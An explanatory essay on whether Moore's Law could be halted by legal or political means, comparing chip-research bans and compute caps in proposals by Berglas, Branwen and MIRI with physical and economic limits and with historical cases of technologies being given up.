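# Could Moore's Law be halted by law or politics? Suppression of chip research compared with physical and economic limits

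## What is Moore's Law, and what would count as stopping it?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip, measured at the chip complexity that gives the lowest cost per transistor, doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965 with an interval of one year and revised it to about two years in 1975. Since then, chips have gone from tens of thousands of components to hundreds of billions. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence assume that this growth will continue, because training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and their price depends on the chips. Despite the name, no theory guarantees the trend, and it could be ended by physics, cost or, in principle, a government.

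### How chips are made

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the type that nearly all chips use, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current flows between two others, the source and the drain. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, which performs a simple operation, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. A processor is built from a very large number of logic gates. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries the transistors and the wiring between them.

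A chip's parts are formed together rather than assembled one by one, a process that the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares to printing in *The End of Moore's Law*. A machine projects patterned light onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and chemical steps add or remove material according to the pattern. Manufacturers make many copies of a circuit side by side on one wafer, then cut them apart. The share of copies that work is called the yield. The printing step is called lithography, and its patterns come from a set of masks. For advanced chips, the masks often cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*, so a design error found late means months of delay and paying for new masks. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and one company, ASML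 in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print with it.

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) estimates that a leading chip factory, or fab, may cost as much as $20 billion, including the research behind its manufacturing process. Few companies can afford that. Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC accounted for 60 percent of the $146 billion that the industry invested in plant and equipment in 2021, according to *Moore's Law and Its Practical Implications*, a briefing from the think tank CSIS.

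Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a node. Nodes have names like "5 nm", but these are no longer measurements. *Moore on Moore*, from the chip-history newsletter The Chip Letter, points out that on the industry's roadmap, 5 nm chips repeat their gates every 48 nanometres and their finest wires every 36. The number in a node's name is therefore a poor guide to how close a chip's features are to the size of an atom.

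### What Moore actually predicted

In 1965 Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains how the cost of each component depends on the number on a chip. For simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each, because the silicon and the package stay about the same. But every added component is another chance of a defect. Past some point, the falling yield of working chips outweighs the saving, and the cost per component rises. Moore estimated that in 1965 this cost was lowest at 50 components per chip.

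A toy calculation with invented numbers gives the same shape of curve. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make however many components it holds, each component works with a probability of 98 percent, and one faulty component ruins the chip. With n components the yield is 0.98ⁿ, so each component on a working chip costs 10/(n × 0.98ⁿ) dollars. That is 66 cents at 25 components, 55 cents at 50 and 75 cents at 100. To move the cheapest point from 50 components to 65,000, the manufacturer must cut the failure rate from one in 50 to about one in 65,000. Making the components smaller would not be enough on its own. From the start, the law described what could be made cheaply and with few defects, not the largest chip that anyone could build.

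The cheapest point had roughly doubled every year, and Moore extended the line for a decade. It was a thin basis. Brooks counts four real data points on the graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for 1962 to 1965. Ten more doublings give

64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536,

which is the 65,000 that Moore forecast for 1975. (The forecast is not perfectly tidy. Moore also expected the cheapest circuit of 1970 to have about 1,000 components, where doubling every year from 64 would give 2,048.) Moore counted all components, including resistors; later usage counts transistors.

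Ten years later, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divided the growth in chip complexity into three sources. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore thought it could add at most another factor of four. The other two sources could continue, so he revised his forecast to slower exponential growth, with complexity doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s and no stop in sight.

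According to The Chip Letter, Moore attributed the popular figure of 18 months to Dave House, an Intel colleague who had predicted computer performance by combining the growing number of transistors with their growing speed.

The two-year version has roughly held, though the pace has slowed somewhat. ITdaily's *Nvidia introduces Rubin and Vera* gives a count of 336 billion transistors for Rubin, an AI processor launched in January 2026. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that they sit on two large pieces of silicon in one package, so each piece holds about 168 billion. Getting there from 65,000 in 1975 takes about 21 doublings in 51 years, or one every 2.4 years. Counting the whole package as one chip makes it 2.3. The comparison is loose, because nobody claims that a giant AI processor is the cheapest way to buy a transistor.

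The companies themselves help keep the trend regular. CSIS describes the two-year rhythm as a timetable in which each firm knows roughly when its rivals will have the next generation and must match them or lose the market. Suppliers and customers plan around the same dates. Unlike a constant of nature, the trend rests partly on shared expectations, so a credible threat of prohibition might slow investment before any ban took effect.

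### Five trends under one name

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's Law dead, and Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, pronounced it "alive and well". They could both have had a point, since people use the name for at least five different quantities:

- transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area;
- cost per transistor;
- speed, meaning how fast transistors switch and how fast a single processor therefore runs;
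- energy per operation;
- price-performance, the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys.

Moore's own statements concern the number of components on a chip and the cost of each. A set of rules from IBM explains why the other improvements occurred alongside these changes for about three decades.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lowers the voltage by the same factor. (The recipe also raises the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ.) The area falls by κ², so κ² as many transistors fit in the same space. Each switches κ times faster. The energy of one switching event is proportional to the capacitance, which is the charge needed per volt, times the square of the voltage. The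 first falls by κ and the second by κ², so the energy falls by κ³. Multiply the three effects together and the power per unit of area comes to

κ² (more transistors) × κ (more switches per second) × 1/κ³ (less energy per switch) = 1.

Under the scaling rules, a chip with twice as many transistors, all running faster, gets no hotter. The IBM group tested the rules by building transistors with κ = 5. Once they rescaled the voltages and currents by five, the small device's electrical behaviour closely matched the large one's.

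In practice, κ was about 1.4 per generation. The table compares that case with one in which the dimensions shrink and the speed rises as before, but the voltage no longer falls.

| Change per generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

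The right-hand column roughly describes the industry's position in the early 2000s. The weakness was already in the 1974 paper. A transistor never turns off completely. Below its threshold voltage the current falls exponentially, and at a given temperature the steepness of that fall does not change as the device shrinks. Lowering the threshold along with everything else therefore increases the leakage exponentially. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) gives figures that imply a hundredfold increase in leakage when the threshold is lowered by about 160 millivolts. Designers therefore had to stop lowering it. With the threshold fixed, reducing the supply voltage saves energy but makes the circuit slower, so the supply voltage hardly fell from the 130 nm generation onward.

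Chipmakers did not follow these rules exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts through the 1980s and into the 1990s for compatibility. Later they roughly doubled clock rates each generation, when smaller transistors alone would have raised them by a factor of 1.4. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit of area had risen 30-fold by 2005. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per chip. The industry had been using up its thermal margin for years before the voltage stopped falling.

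After 2004, speed gains slowed sharply while transistor counts kept rising, which is the best evidence that the five trends can diverge. The performance of a single processor had grown about 100-fold per decade before 2004, and the National Research Council put the rate afterwards at about twofold. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* noted that an Intel processor from 2014 had a base clock of 4.0 gigahertz, only marginally faster than a Pentium 4 from 2004. But the 2014 chip could do far more work in total because designers had used the additional transistors for parallel units, including four processor cores, instead of a faster clock.

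Energy efficiency also kept improving, but more slowly. Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, cites estimates that the number of computations per unit of electricity doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, and every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. Price-performance came to depend on whether software could split its work among many processing units, which much ordinary software could not do. Graphics processors were built for work that splits easily, and AI training is such work. This is a large part of why the end of Dennard scaling affected AI less than desktop programs.

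The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the law could not have run for decades without Dennard's rules, because chips would have melted. That seems right for the first thirty years, but transistor counts kept growing after the rules failed. Density is still rising, while the fall in cost per transistor has flattened. Anyone who says Moore's Law has stopped, or proposes to stop it, needs to say which of the five they mean.

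### Three kinds of halt

The same care is needed about the word "stop". A government could aim at three different things.

Stopping Moore's Law could mean ending improvement while production continues. Under a research ban, fabs would keep making existing designs, but nobody could lawfully develop better ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, expects that manufacturers would find some further savings in their existing processes and that prices would then level off. The world's stock of computing would still grow, since the fabs would keep running. Burns proposes a related measure, a legal limit on transistor density that would leave research unrestricted. Its aims are to cut energy use and open the market to new firms. The energy argument looks doubtful because the table above shows that smaller transistors use less energy per switch even when the voltage does not fall,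 though Burns thinks an industry that pursued efficiency directly would have found other ways to save energy.

Regulation could also end or cap chip production while research continues. Branwen argues that new knowledge would be of little use without large fabs, because manufacturers could only make small, expensive batches. A cap is milder than a shutdown, and its effect depends heavily on the unit being capped. If a treaty fixed the number of chips made each year and transistors per chip kept doubling every two years, the number of transistors produced annually would still grow 32-fold in a decade. A cap on total computing capacity would prevent this, but capacity is harder to measure than the number of chips.

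The third option is to restrict how chips are used without limiting the chips themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would forbid training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for training runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The group, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also considered dismantling existing chips and their supply chain, which might leave a country that broke the agreement a decade or more from the hardware it needed. They chose the more permissive plan to keep today's AI in use.

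Under a training cap of this sort, chips could keep improving, which would gradually make the cap harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If price-performance doubled every two years, the same computing power would cost about $16,000 ten years later, and inspectors would have many more potential violators to watch. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about software, which is why they would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Moderate and drastic proposals differ partly on whether a lasting limit on chip use also requires a limit on chip improvement.

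The long record of Moore's Law tells us little about how a deliberate halt would work. Branwen observes that in more than sixty years nobody seriously tried to slow it down, and governments subsidised it as a strategic asset. The obstacles it has survived were technical, not legal. A physical limit applies to every country at once, and no parliament can repeal it. A limit set by cost depends on demand, because the next node gets built if buyers will pay enough. A legal limit holds only where someone enforces it, and engineers would still know how to continue and may want to. The question is which of the three halts politics could bring about, and how each would differ from the slowdown that physics and economics may produce on their own.

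## What would a legal halt to chip research forbid, and could it be enforced?

Most people who have proposed banning better chips were worried about artificial intelligence, and they chose chips because software looked impossible to control. Anyone with a laptop can write a program and copy it in seconds, while making a modern processor takes a vast factory, thousands of specialists and machines that only one company makes. Between 2008 and 2025, the proposals developed from a short passage in an online essay to a draft treaty with numbered clauses. The added detail makes it easier to see which parts a government could enforce.

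### The first proposals

Anthony Berglas made the case early and bluntly. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, argued that a computer able to program as well as a person could improve its own code, then let the improved version do the same, and soon leave people far behind. Berglas saw no way to stop the programmers. The human genome would fit on an audio CD of about 700 megabytes (MB), and very little of it seems to account for the difference in intelligence between people and chimpanzees. About 1.5 percent of DNA codes for genes, perhaps 10 percent of that has to do with intelligence, and about 1 percent differs between the two species:

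700 MB × 0.015 × 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 MB.

On this very crude estimate, the missing program is tiny, and a few clever insights might be enough to write it. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Berglas's point that chips, by contrast, require ultra-pure silicon, extremely complex designs and precise machinery, and can't be made in a garage. Berglas therefore wanted governments to make faster chips illegal, much as they restrict the fuel for nuclear bombs.

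In the same essay, Berglas estimated that a machine 10,000 times as fast as a desktop computer of the time should at least roughly match the whole brain. Desktops could already understand speech almost as well as people, a task that seems to take up well over 0.01 percent of the brain. They would need about 13 doublings, or 27 years at Moore's pace, to become 10,000 times as fast, so a ban could hold them back. But Berglas also expected that engineers could soon build such a machine from specialised hardware. A ban on faster chips does not stop anyone from buying more of the chips that already exist, and AI companies have since connected them by the tens of thousands.

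Berglas called the moratorium a crude solution that might delay disaster by a few decades or centuries. According to Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of proposals, which *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes, Berglas no longer believes that anyone can effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent human-level AI.

Gwern Branwen independently identified the same weak point in 2012 and worked out the argument in more detail. *Slowing Moore's Law* starts from two possible routes to human-level AI. One is to simulate a human brain, which would take from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second by the estimates Branwen cites. The other is to write an intelligent program from scratch, which might take far fewer. Slower hardware would therefore reduce the chance that the first human-level AI is a brain simulation, which some people consider the more dangerous kind. Branwen was asking whether a government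 could change which kind comes first, a more modest aim than stopping AI. Today's AI systems are programs of the second kind, and they have turned out to need enormous amounts of hardware too.

From there the argument goes through the factories. Faster processors come only from leading-edge fabs, and the companies that own such fabs have become few. About 20 manufacturers could produce chips at the 130 nm node, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm. Much of the rest of the industry designs chips and pays someone else to make them. Branwen compares this structure to a bow tie, with many suppliers on one side, countless uses on the other, and a handful of fabs at the knot. An authority that controlled the knot would control the trend. It could withhold research subsidies, regulate the fabs or penalise companies that kept improving. (The essay concerns states. Branwen rejects terrorism as useless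 for the purpose.)

If regulatory pressure scattered the industry into many small fabs, they would be harder to watch, but Branwen argues that the regulator would still get the slowdown it wanted. Companies built giant fabs because the savings from scale are very large, so small fabs would make chips much more expensive and slow their development. This seems right for leading-edge processors. The argument applies less to older kinds of chip, which far more companies can make, but a ban on improvement would not need to cover those.

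### What the draft treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the idea into a draft agreement. Its main provision is a training cap, but Article VIII also restricts four kinds of research, two of which concern hardware: any advance in the fabrication of "AI-relevant chips or chip components", and the design of AI chips that perform better or use less energy.

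A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but each state would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would be illegal throughout the agreement's territory, and states could not fund, host, teach or publish it, or supply tools for it. The draft does not assign any particular chip research to either class, so the division would decide where the boundary lies and could move it later. In an emergency, the director of the division's parent body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

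The version of *Article VIII* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same two hardware clauses word for word. Its software clauses are much broader, covering anything that makes frontier AI models more capable or efficient and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues limit the software restrictions to work that would bring superintelligence significantly closer or dramatically reduce the computation it needs. They do not narrow the hardware clauses in the same way, though their article begins with a general statement that it restricts only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. A company with a slightly better chip could argue that this statement exempts its work, while an inspector could point to the clause on better chips.

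Scher and colleagues give two reasons for a treaty on AI training to cover chip research as well. Inspectors can track AI chips because making them is so complicated and happens in so few places, and research into new manufacturing methods could end that. AI chips also become substantially more efficient every year, and a data centre that needs less electricity for the same work is harder for inspectors to notice. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the agreement, adds that better hardware gradually makes it easier to train a dangerous model. The ban on better chips, which was Berglas's whole plan, serves here to support the training cap, and Scher and colleagues would presumably need it less if they had another way to verify the cap.

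Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every AI chip from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly to a registered data centre, and any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also choose to cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand a little for approved uses, but it would prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

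A cap on the number of chips does little if each chip keeps improving, but Article VIII would keep chips roughly as they are. Together, the two clauses would come close to limiting how fast the world's stock of AI computing can grow, which is more drastic than either clause seems on its own.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another under supervision, but each sale of AI chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both council members. Scher and colleagues reason that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab could supply a country with chips for many years after the country withdrew. If monitoring proved impossible, the alternative would be to ban all new AI chips. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that such a ban would lower the risk that chips go astray but would also forgo all the useful work they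 could have done. Inspectors would still have to check that the fabs had closed or were making something else.

### Plans that leave chip research alone

Other proposals would cap AI training without restricting research into chip design or manufacturing. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), for example, sets the same initial limit as Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ operations for one AI system, and requires regulation above 10²¹. States would report how much advanced hardware they have and where it is. Members would review the limit together at least once a year, on the assumption that dangerous systems will need less and less computation.

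This is a different way to address the problem that Article VIII covers. Lowering the limit can make up for better software, which produces a more capable model from the same number of operations. It works less well against better hardware, which makes those operations cheaper. Under Miotti's proposal, states would probably have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters, while under Scher and colleagues' proposal they would try to keep the clusters from shrinking.

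*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) takes a plan for restraining AI from the draft agreement, which Barnett co-wrote, and asks how governments might lose the ability to carry it out. Slowing AI down would require many of the same controls as stopping it, because both would require governments to monitor training. The plan includes limits on research, and Barnett's two examples are work that makes general-purpose AI more capable and work on spreading one training run over many places. Neither example is research on better chips. For hardware, Barnett would track the chips, monitor their use and keep the supply chain concentrated.

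People who call for slower AI development are not necessarily asking for an end to Moore's Law. Nvidia could keep releasing faster processors under a cap on training or a required wait between models. A ban on chip research is a separate demand, and MIRI's treaty text is unusual in including it explicitly.

### Why a ban might be enforceable

The production of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, in 2025 Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC made around 90 percent of their most advanced logic chips, which are the main processors. Most of these came from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants could run. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed close by to feed them data, and two or three companies dominated that market. All the leading chip plants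 depended on ASML's EUV machines.

MIRI wants an agreement, so it has an interest in finding the supply chain easy to control, but people with other concerns describe the industry similarly. In EconoFact's *On the Economics, Geopolitics and Technological Challenges of AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller contrasts Saudi Arabia, which produces 10 or 15 percent of the world's oil, with Taiwan, which by his figure makes 99 percent of the graphics processors that AI relies on. His figure is higher than the 90 percent above because it covers a different product and a whole country. Scher and colleagues themselves mention one important exception, an emerging supply chain in China that already produces some notable AI chips.

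Fabs are also hard to hide. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Intel's description of building Fab 42, which called for 10.5 million hours of labour, 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel and a crane that arrived in about 250 truckloads. A finished fab may draw around 60 megawatts of electricity. Illegal drugs, by contrast, come from small laboratories that use old and fairly simple chemistry. Branwen observes that even counterfeit electronics tend to come from ordinary factories whose owners or local officials tolerate it. This supports the argument that fabs are hard to run in secret, but it also shows that a ban might fail if a registered factory could do illegal work with its own government's help.

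Research into new ways of making transistors would be harder to conceal than research into AI algorithms, because it needs a large fab, as production does. An engineer can test a new algorithm on whatever computers are available, but testing a new way of making transistors means running wafers through very expensive equipment many times and finding out why most of them fail. Designing a chip takes mainly engineers and software, so a design team would be easier to conceal, but its design is of little use until a fab manufactures it. Inspectors at the fab could compare new products with a list of approved ones. Scher and colleagues say AI chips are currently easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

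Supporters of a ban also expect most people to obey it. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that a law against publishing clever new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies. The figure is a guess about software, but the argument works better for chips. If one person in a thousand ignored the law, five of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies would do so, and five good researchers might make real progress on an algorithm. In a hardware workforce of a million, a thousand people would ignore it, but they could do little without a company willing to lend them a fab. The law would therefore mainly need to deter companies, which have factories, bank accounts and shareholders to lose.

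### Where enforcement would be difficult

To verify the bans on research, Scher and colleagues would have officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. That may be feasible for AI, where they think only a few hundred people are critical to the frontier. But they estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ a million people, which looks like a serious obstacle because no agency could monitor that many in this way.

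The figure of 896,000 counts every employee of ten companies, including those in sales, accounting and maintenance. More than half of them, 471,000, work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and much else. Scher and colleagues say that the crucial chip researchers may number only a few thousand, which would make the task about as large as the one for AI. They also suggest that it would be easier to monitor the companies and leave most individuals alone, because a small group of engineers could not build a fab by itself. That is a good reply to the objection about numbers, but it leaves the harder problem of what the monitors should look for.

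Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. For data centres, they avoid the question by measuring a cluster's total computing power, whatever chips it contains. Inspectors can do this once the machines are in place, but it does not help an official decide whether a laboratory may study a new transistor. The same manufacturing processes produce AI processors and smartphone chips, so almost any advance at the leading edge is relevant to AI.

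Scher and colleagues hope that their research restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI. This is plausible for finished products, because phone chips and AI chips are easy to tell apart, but it seems too optimistic for manufacturing research. If TSMC could lawfully develop a better process for phones, it would also have a better process for AI chips, and the only rule left to enforce would be a ban on using it for them. If TSMC could not develop that process, phones and laptops would stop improving too. The limit on transistor density that Burns proposes would at least be clear, since it would apply to every chip, and Burns openly accepts that it would affect products outside AI.

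Routine production raises a similar difficulty. Engineers in a working fab constantly adjust the process to reduce defects, and some of what they learn is useful for the next generation. A law that permits production can hardly forbid these adjustments. The division would have to decide when a better yield becomes an "advancement in fabrication", probably with advice from the companies it was regulating. It could put routine yield work in the controlled class and prohibit only the development of new nodes. That rule would be workable, but it would let costs keep falling for a while.

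Domestic law could be an obstacle too, at least in the United States. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, government agencies can order an inventor not to publish a patent application, or even use the invention, on grounds of national security. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further and made certain information secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. Scher and colleagues cite both laws as precedents, but note that the courts have never settled whether the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule is compatible with free speech. The courts' best chance to decide came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. Chip research is a much larger field than bomb design and most of it has peaceful uses, so a ban on publishing it would invite the same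 free speech challenge, and the government would have a weaker case.

### The politics of a ban

The ban would work only if governments wanted to enforce it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. China would therefore need to be in the agreement from the start, and the draft gives it as much power as the United States. The Executive Council needs consensus for every proactive decision, even challenge inspections, which give a country 24 hours to open a suspected site. The council would at first have only two members, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories.

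The draft partly compensates for this. Each side would keep using its own intelligence services, and members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Whistleblowers would matter more for detecting research, because satellites and electricity records can reveal a fab but cannot easily show whether the engineers inside are working on the next node.

In 2012, Branwen considered Chinese participation a remote possibility. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives several reasons: the Chinese government's legitimacy rests on economic growth, large chip companies would be powerful enough to defend themselves, and officials tend to see international agreements as tools of a system stacked against China. They also claim the right to develop as the West did. Branwen expected many of these attitudes to soften by 2040, especially as China came to benefit from a stable international order, but did not think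 this would be enough to secure its participation.

Article VIII also gives China a more specific reason to refuse. Its chipmakers are behind TSMC, and the article has no exception for a country that wants to develop what another country already has. Buying the equipment would require American consent. Taken literally, a research ban would make China's disadvantage in manufacturing permanent. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement. It is doubtful that Beijing would see the two losses as equal, and a treaty that people could defend there would probably have to let China catch up to some agreed level first.

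Other governments would have to join too, because many key companies are outside the United States and China. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean. Including Taiwan would be especially difficult because China regards it as a breakaway province. The draft suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else, which seems more plausible than the two agreeing with each other.

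MIRI responds to doubts about political will by arguing that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is more risk than anyone accepts elsewhere. It does not claim that leaders understood this in 2025. It sketches a gradual path for the two countries, which would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would then track its own chips, and later they would notify each other of large training runs and test ways of verifying limits. Binding restrictions on research would come near the end. This path gives the two governments a way to reach a treaty if they are already worried. Berglas's 2008 proposal also depended on worried governments but offered them no path at all, so this is some progress.

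Economic growth may be governments' strongest reason to refuse a ban. Branwen writes that a ban would probably limit how far the price of processing power could fall, which would be worst for cheap embedded chips and for buyers in poor countries. Many business plans also assume another decade or more of improvement. Because slower growth leads to deaths, Branwen argues, a ban would need a very solid justification, which he does not attempt to provide in the essay.

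Scher and colleagues try to limit the harm of a freeze by letting existing AI systems keep running and fabs keep working. A freeze would still deprive medicine, science and ordinary business of better computers. The draft exempts AI research for useful applications in those fields, but it has no matching exemption for chips. They argue that a catastrophe would be far worse, but anyone who thinks one unlikely has little reason to accept the freeze.

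When Branwen's essay appeared in 2012, readers also objected that if rich customers and companies would pay ten times the price for computers, the industry could survive a severe shortage and finance further progress. This seems plausible. If price-performance doubles every two years, a tenfold price increase gives buyers the same value for money as about six and a half years earlier, and businesses managed with the computers of six years ago. Companies now buy AI processors in huge numbers at around $31,000 each.

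Branwen answered that such an increase would be catastrophic for data centres, where costs such as electricity already dominate the bill. But more expensive processors would then add proportionally less to the bill, so the answer partly supports the objection. A better reply is to distinguish a production cap from a research ban. A cap would make chips scarce and push prices up, and existing manufacturers might profit from that. A research ban would still let them make as many of the approved chips as people wanted to buy. They could spend the extra money on more fabs of the existing kind, but they could not lawfully spend it on developing a better process. High prices would threaten a research ban mainly by giving companies and governments more to gain from getting it repealed.

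### How long the bottleneck could last

The case for enforcement depends heavily on how few countries and companies can make advanced chips and the equipment they require, and this could change. Barnett thinks governments could track new AI chips considerably more easily than those already sold. That advantage would shrink if more countries acquired leading-edge fabs, or if more companies learned to make the memory and the lithography machines. Barnett classes such a loss as difficult to reverse, because a country that has built an industry will not readily close it.

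A more speculative danger is a new manufacturing method that does not need a giant fab. Barnett considers this unlikely in the near term, since new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Developing such a method would also require the kind of research that Article VIII forbids, so a ban that began early and held would help to keep itself enforceable. Enforcement would be harder if the ban began after the discovery, because chips could then be made at smaller sites, more like Berglas's garage.

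AI could weaken restrictions on research. Interviews and employment records rely on people doing the research, and Barnett warns that they would be far less effective once AI systems could do it instead. Barnett is writing about AI research, but chip design has the same problem because so much of it takes place in software. Manufacturing is less exposed because, although an AI system might propose a better process, someone would still have to test it in a fab.

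Political conditions could also get worse. An agreement between the United States and China is plausible partly because they dominate AI and might bring their allies along. If power were spread among more countries, they would have more governments to persuade and less influence over them. A war between the two would make even basic negotiations impossible, and might convince both that they urgently needed better chips. Barnett also expects public resistance to a halt to grow as people come to depend on AI and as investors put money into data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. AI companies would also have more money for lobbying.

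For now, Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, a much milder measure than a research ban. The controls would keep fabs in a few countries, or at a minimum let the equipment spread only to places that would probably accept inspections later. Barnett describes such measures as relatively cheap. They would let Moore's Law continue at TSMC and its suppliers while preserving the option to stop it. Barnett admits that nobody can say how far the hardware could spread before that option disappeared, and so recommends acting early.

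## Has any society given up a profitable technology?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues that it is common for societies to slow down a technology. This contradicts sceptics who say that societies never refuse a useful technology, and who therefore doubt that governments would ever want to ban better chips. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that seem to have advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. One of Grace's options for slowing AI is to regulate the production and sale of computing hardware.

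Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, takes the opposite view in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. According to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), he argues that technologies with uses across the whole economy spread by default, and that attempts to contain them have nearly always failed in the long run. Both sides have plenty of examples, but some of the most popular ones are historically inaccurate, and in many others the people who held back had little money to lose.

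### Guns in Japan and ships in China

*Slowing Moore's Law* cites two old cases as proof that political will can reverse even a dramatic technology. One is the suppression of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868. *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, calls it a 250-year ban. The best-known version comes from Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, in which the samurai mastered the gun and then went back to the sword.

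Historians of Japan generally reject that version. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths and controlled their orders, but they never banned guns outright. Regional lords kept arsenals, and farmers owned large numbers of guns for driving boar off their crops. But guns nearly stopped improving. Japan was at peace and had little contact with foreign armies, so hardly anyone needed a better gun, and most Japanese guns in 1850 were still matchlocks of an old design. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country rearmed within a few decades. The actual history resembles a research ban more than the myth does, because people kept using the old design while development stalled. However, the stall depended on Japan having no serious rival for two centuries.

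The other case is Ming China, which sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages between 1405 and 1433, as far as East Africa, and then stopped. Historians attribute the end of the voyages more to their expense and the Mongol threat in the north than to the rejection of seafaring described in popular accounts. The fleets carried envoys and gifts as well as goods, and probably never paid for themselves. Private merchants kept trading overseas, often illegally, and the court legalised much of the trade in 1567. China gave up an expensive state programme, so the case is more like the end of the Moon landings than the closing of a profitable industry.

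### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are a better test, because governments wanted them badly. By Verfassungsblog's count, countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden had the capability to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and formally gave up in 1968. Harrison attributes this to doubts about whether a small arsenal would deter anyone, the cost to the welfare state, and a turn in public opinion. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991, hesitated, and had given it up by 1995 with American money and technical help. Historians disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contributed, since many of the countries that went without nuclear weapons could count on American protection.

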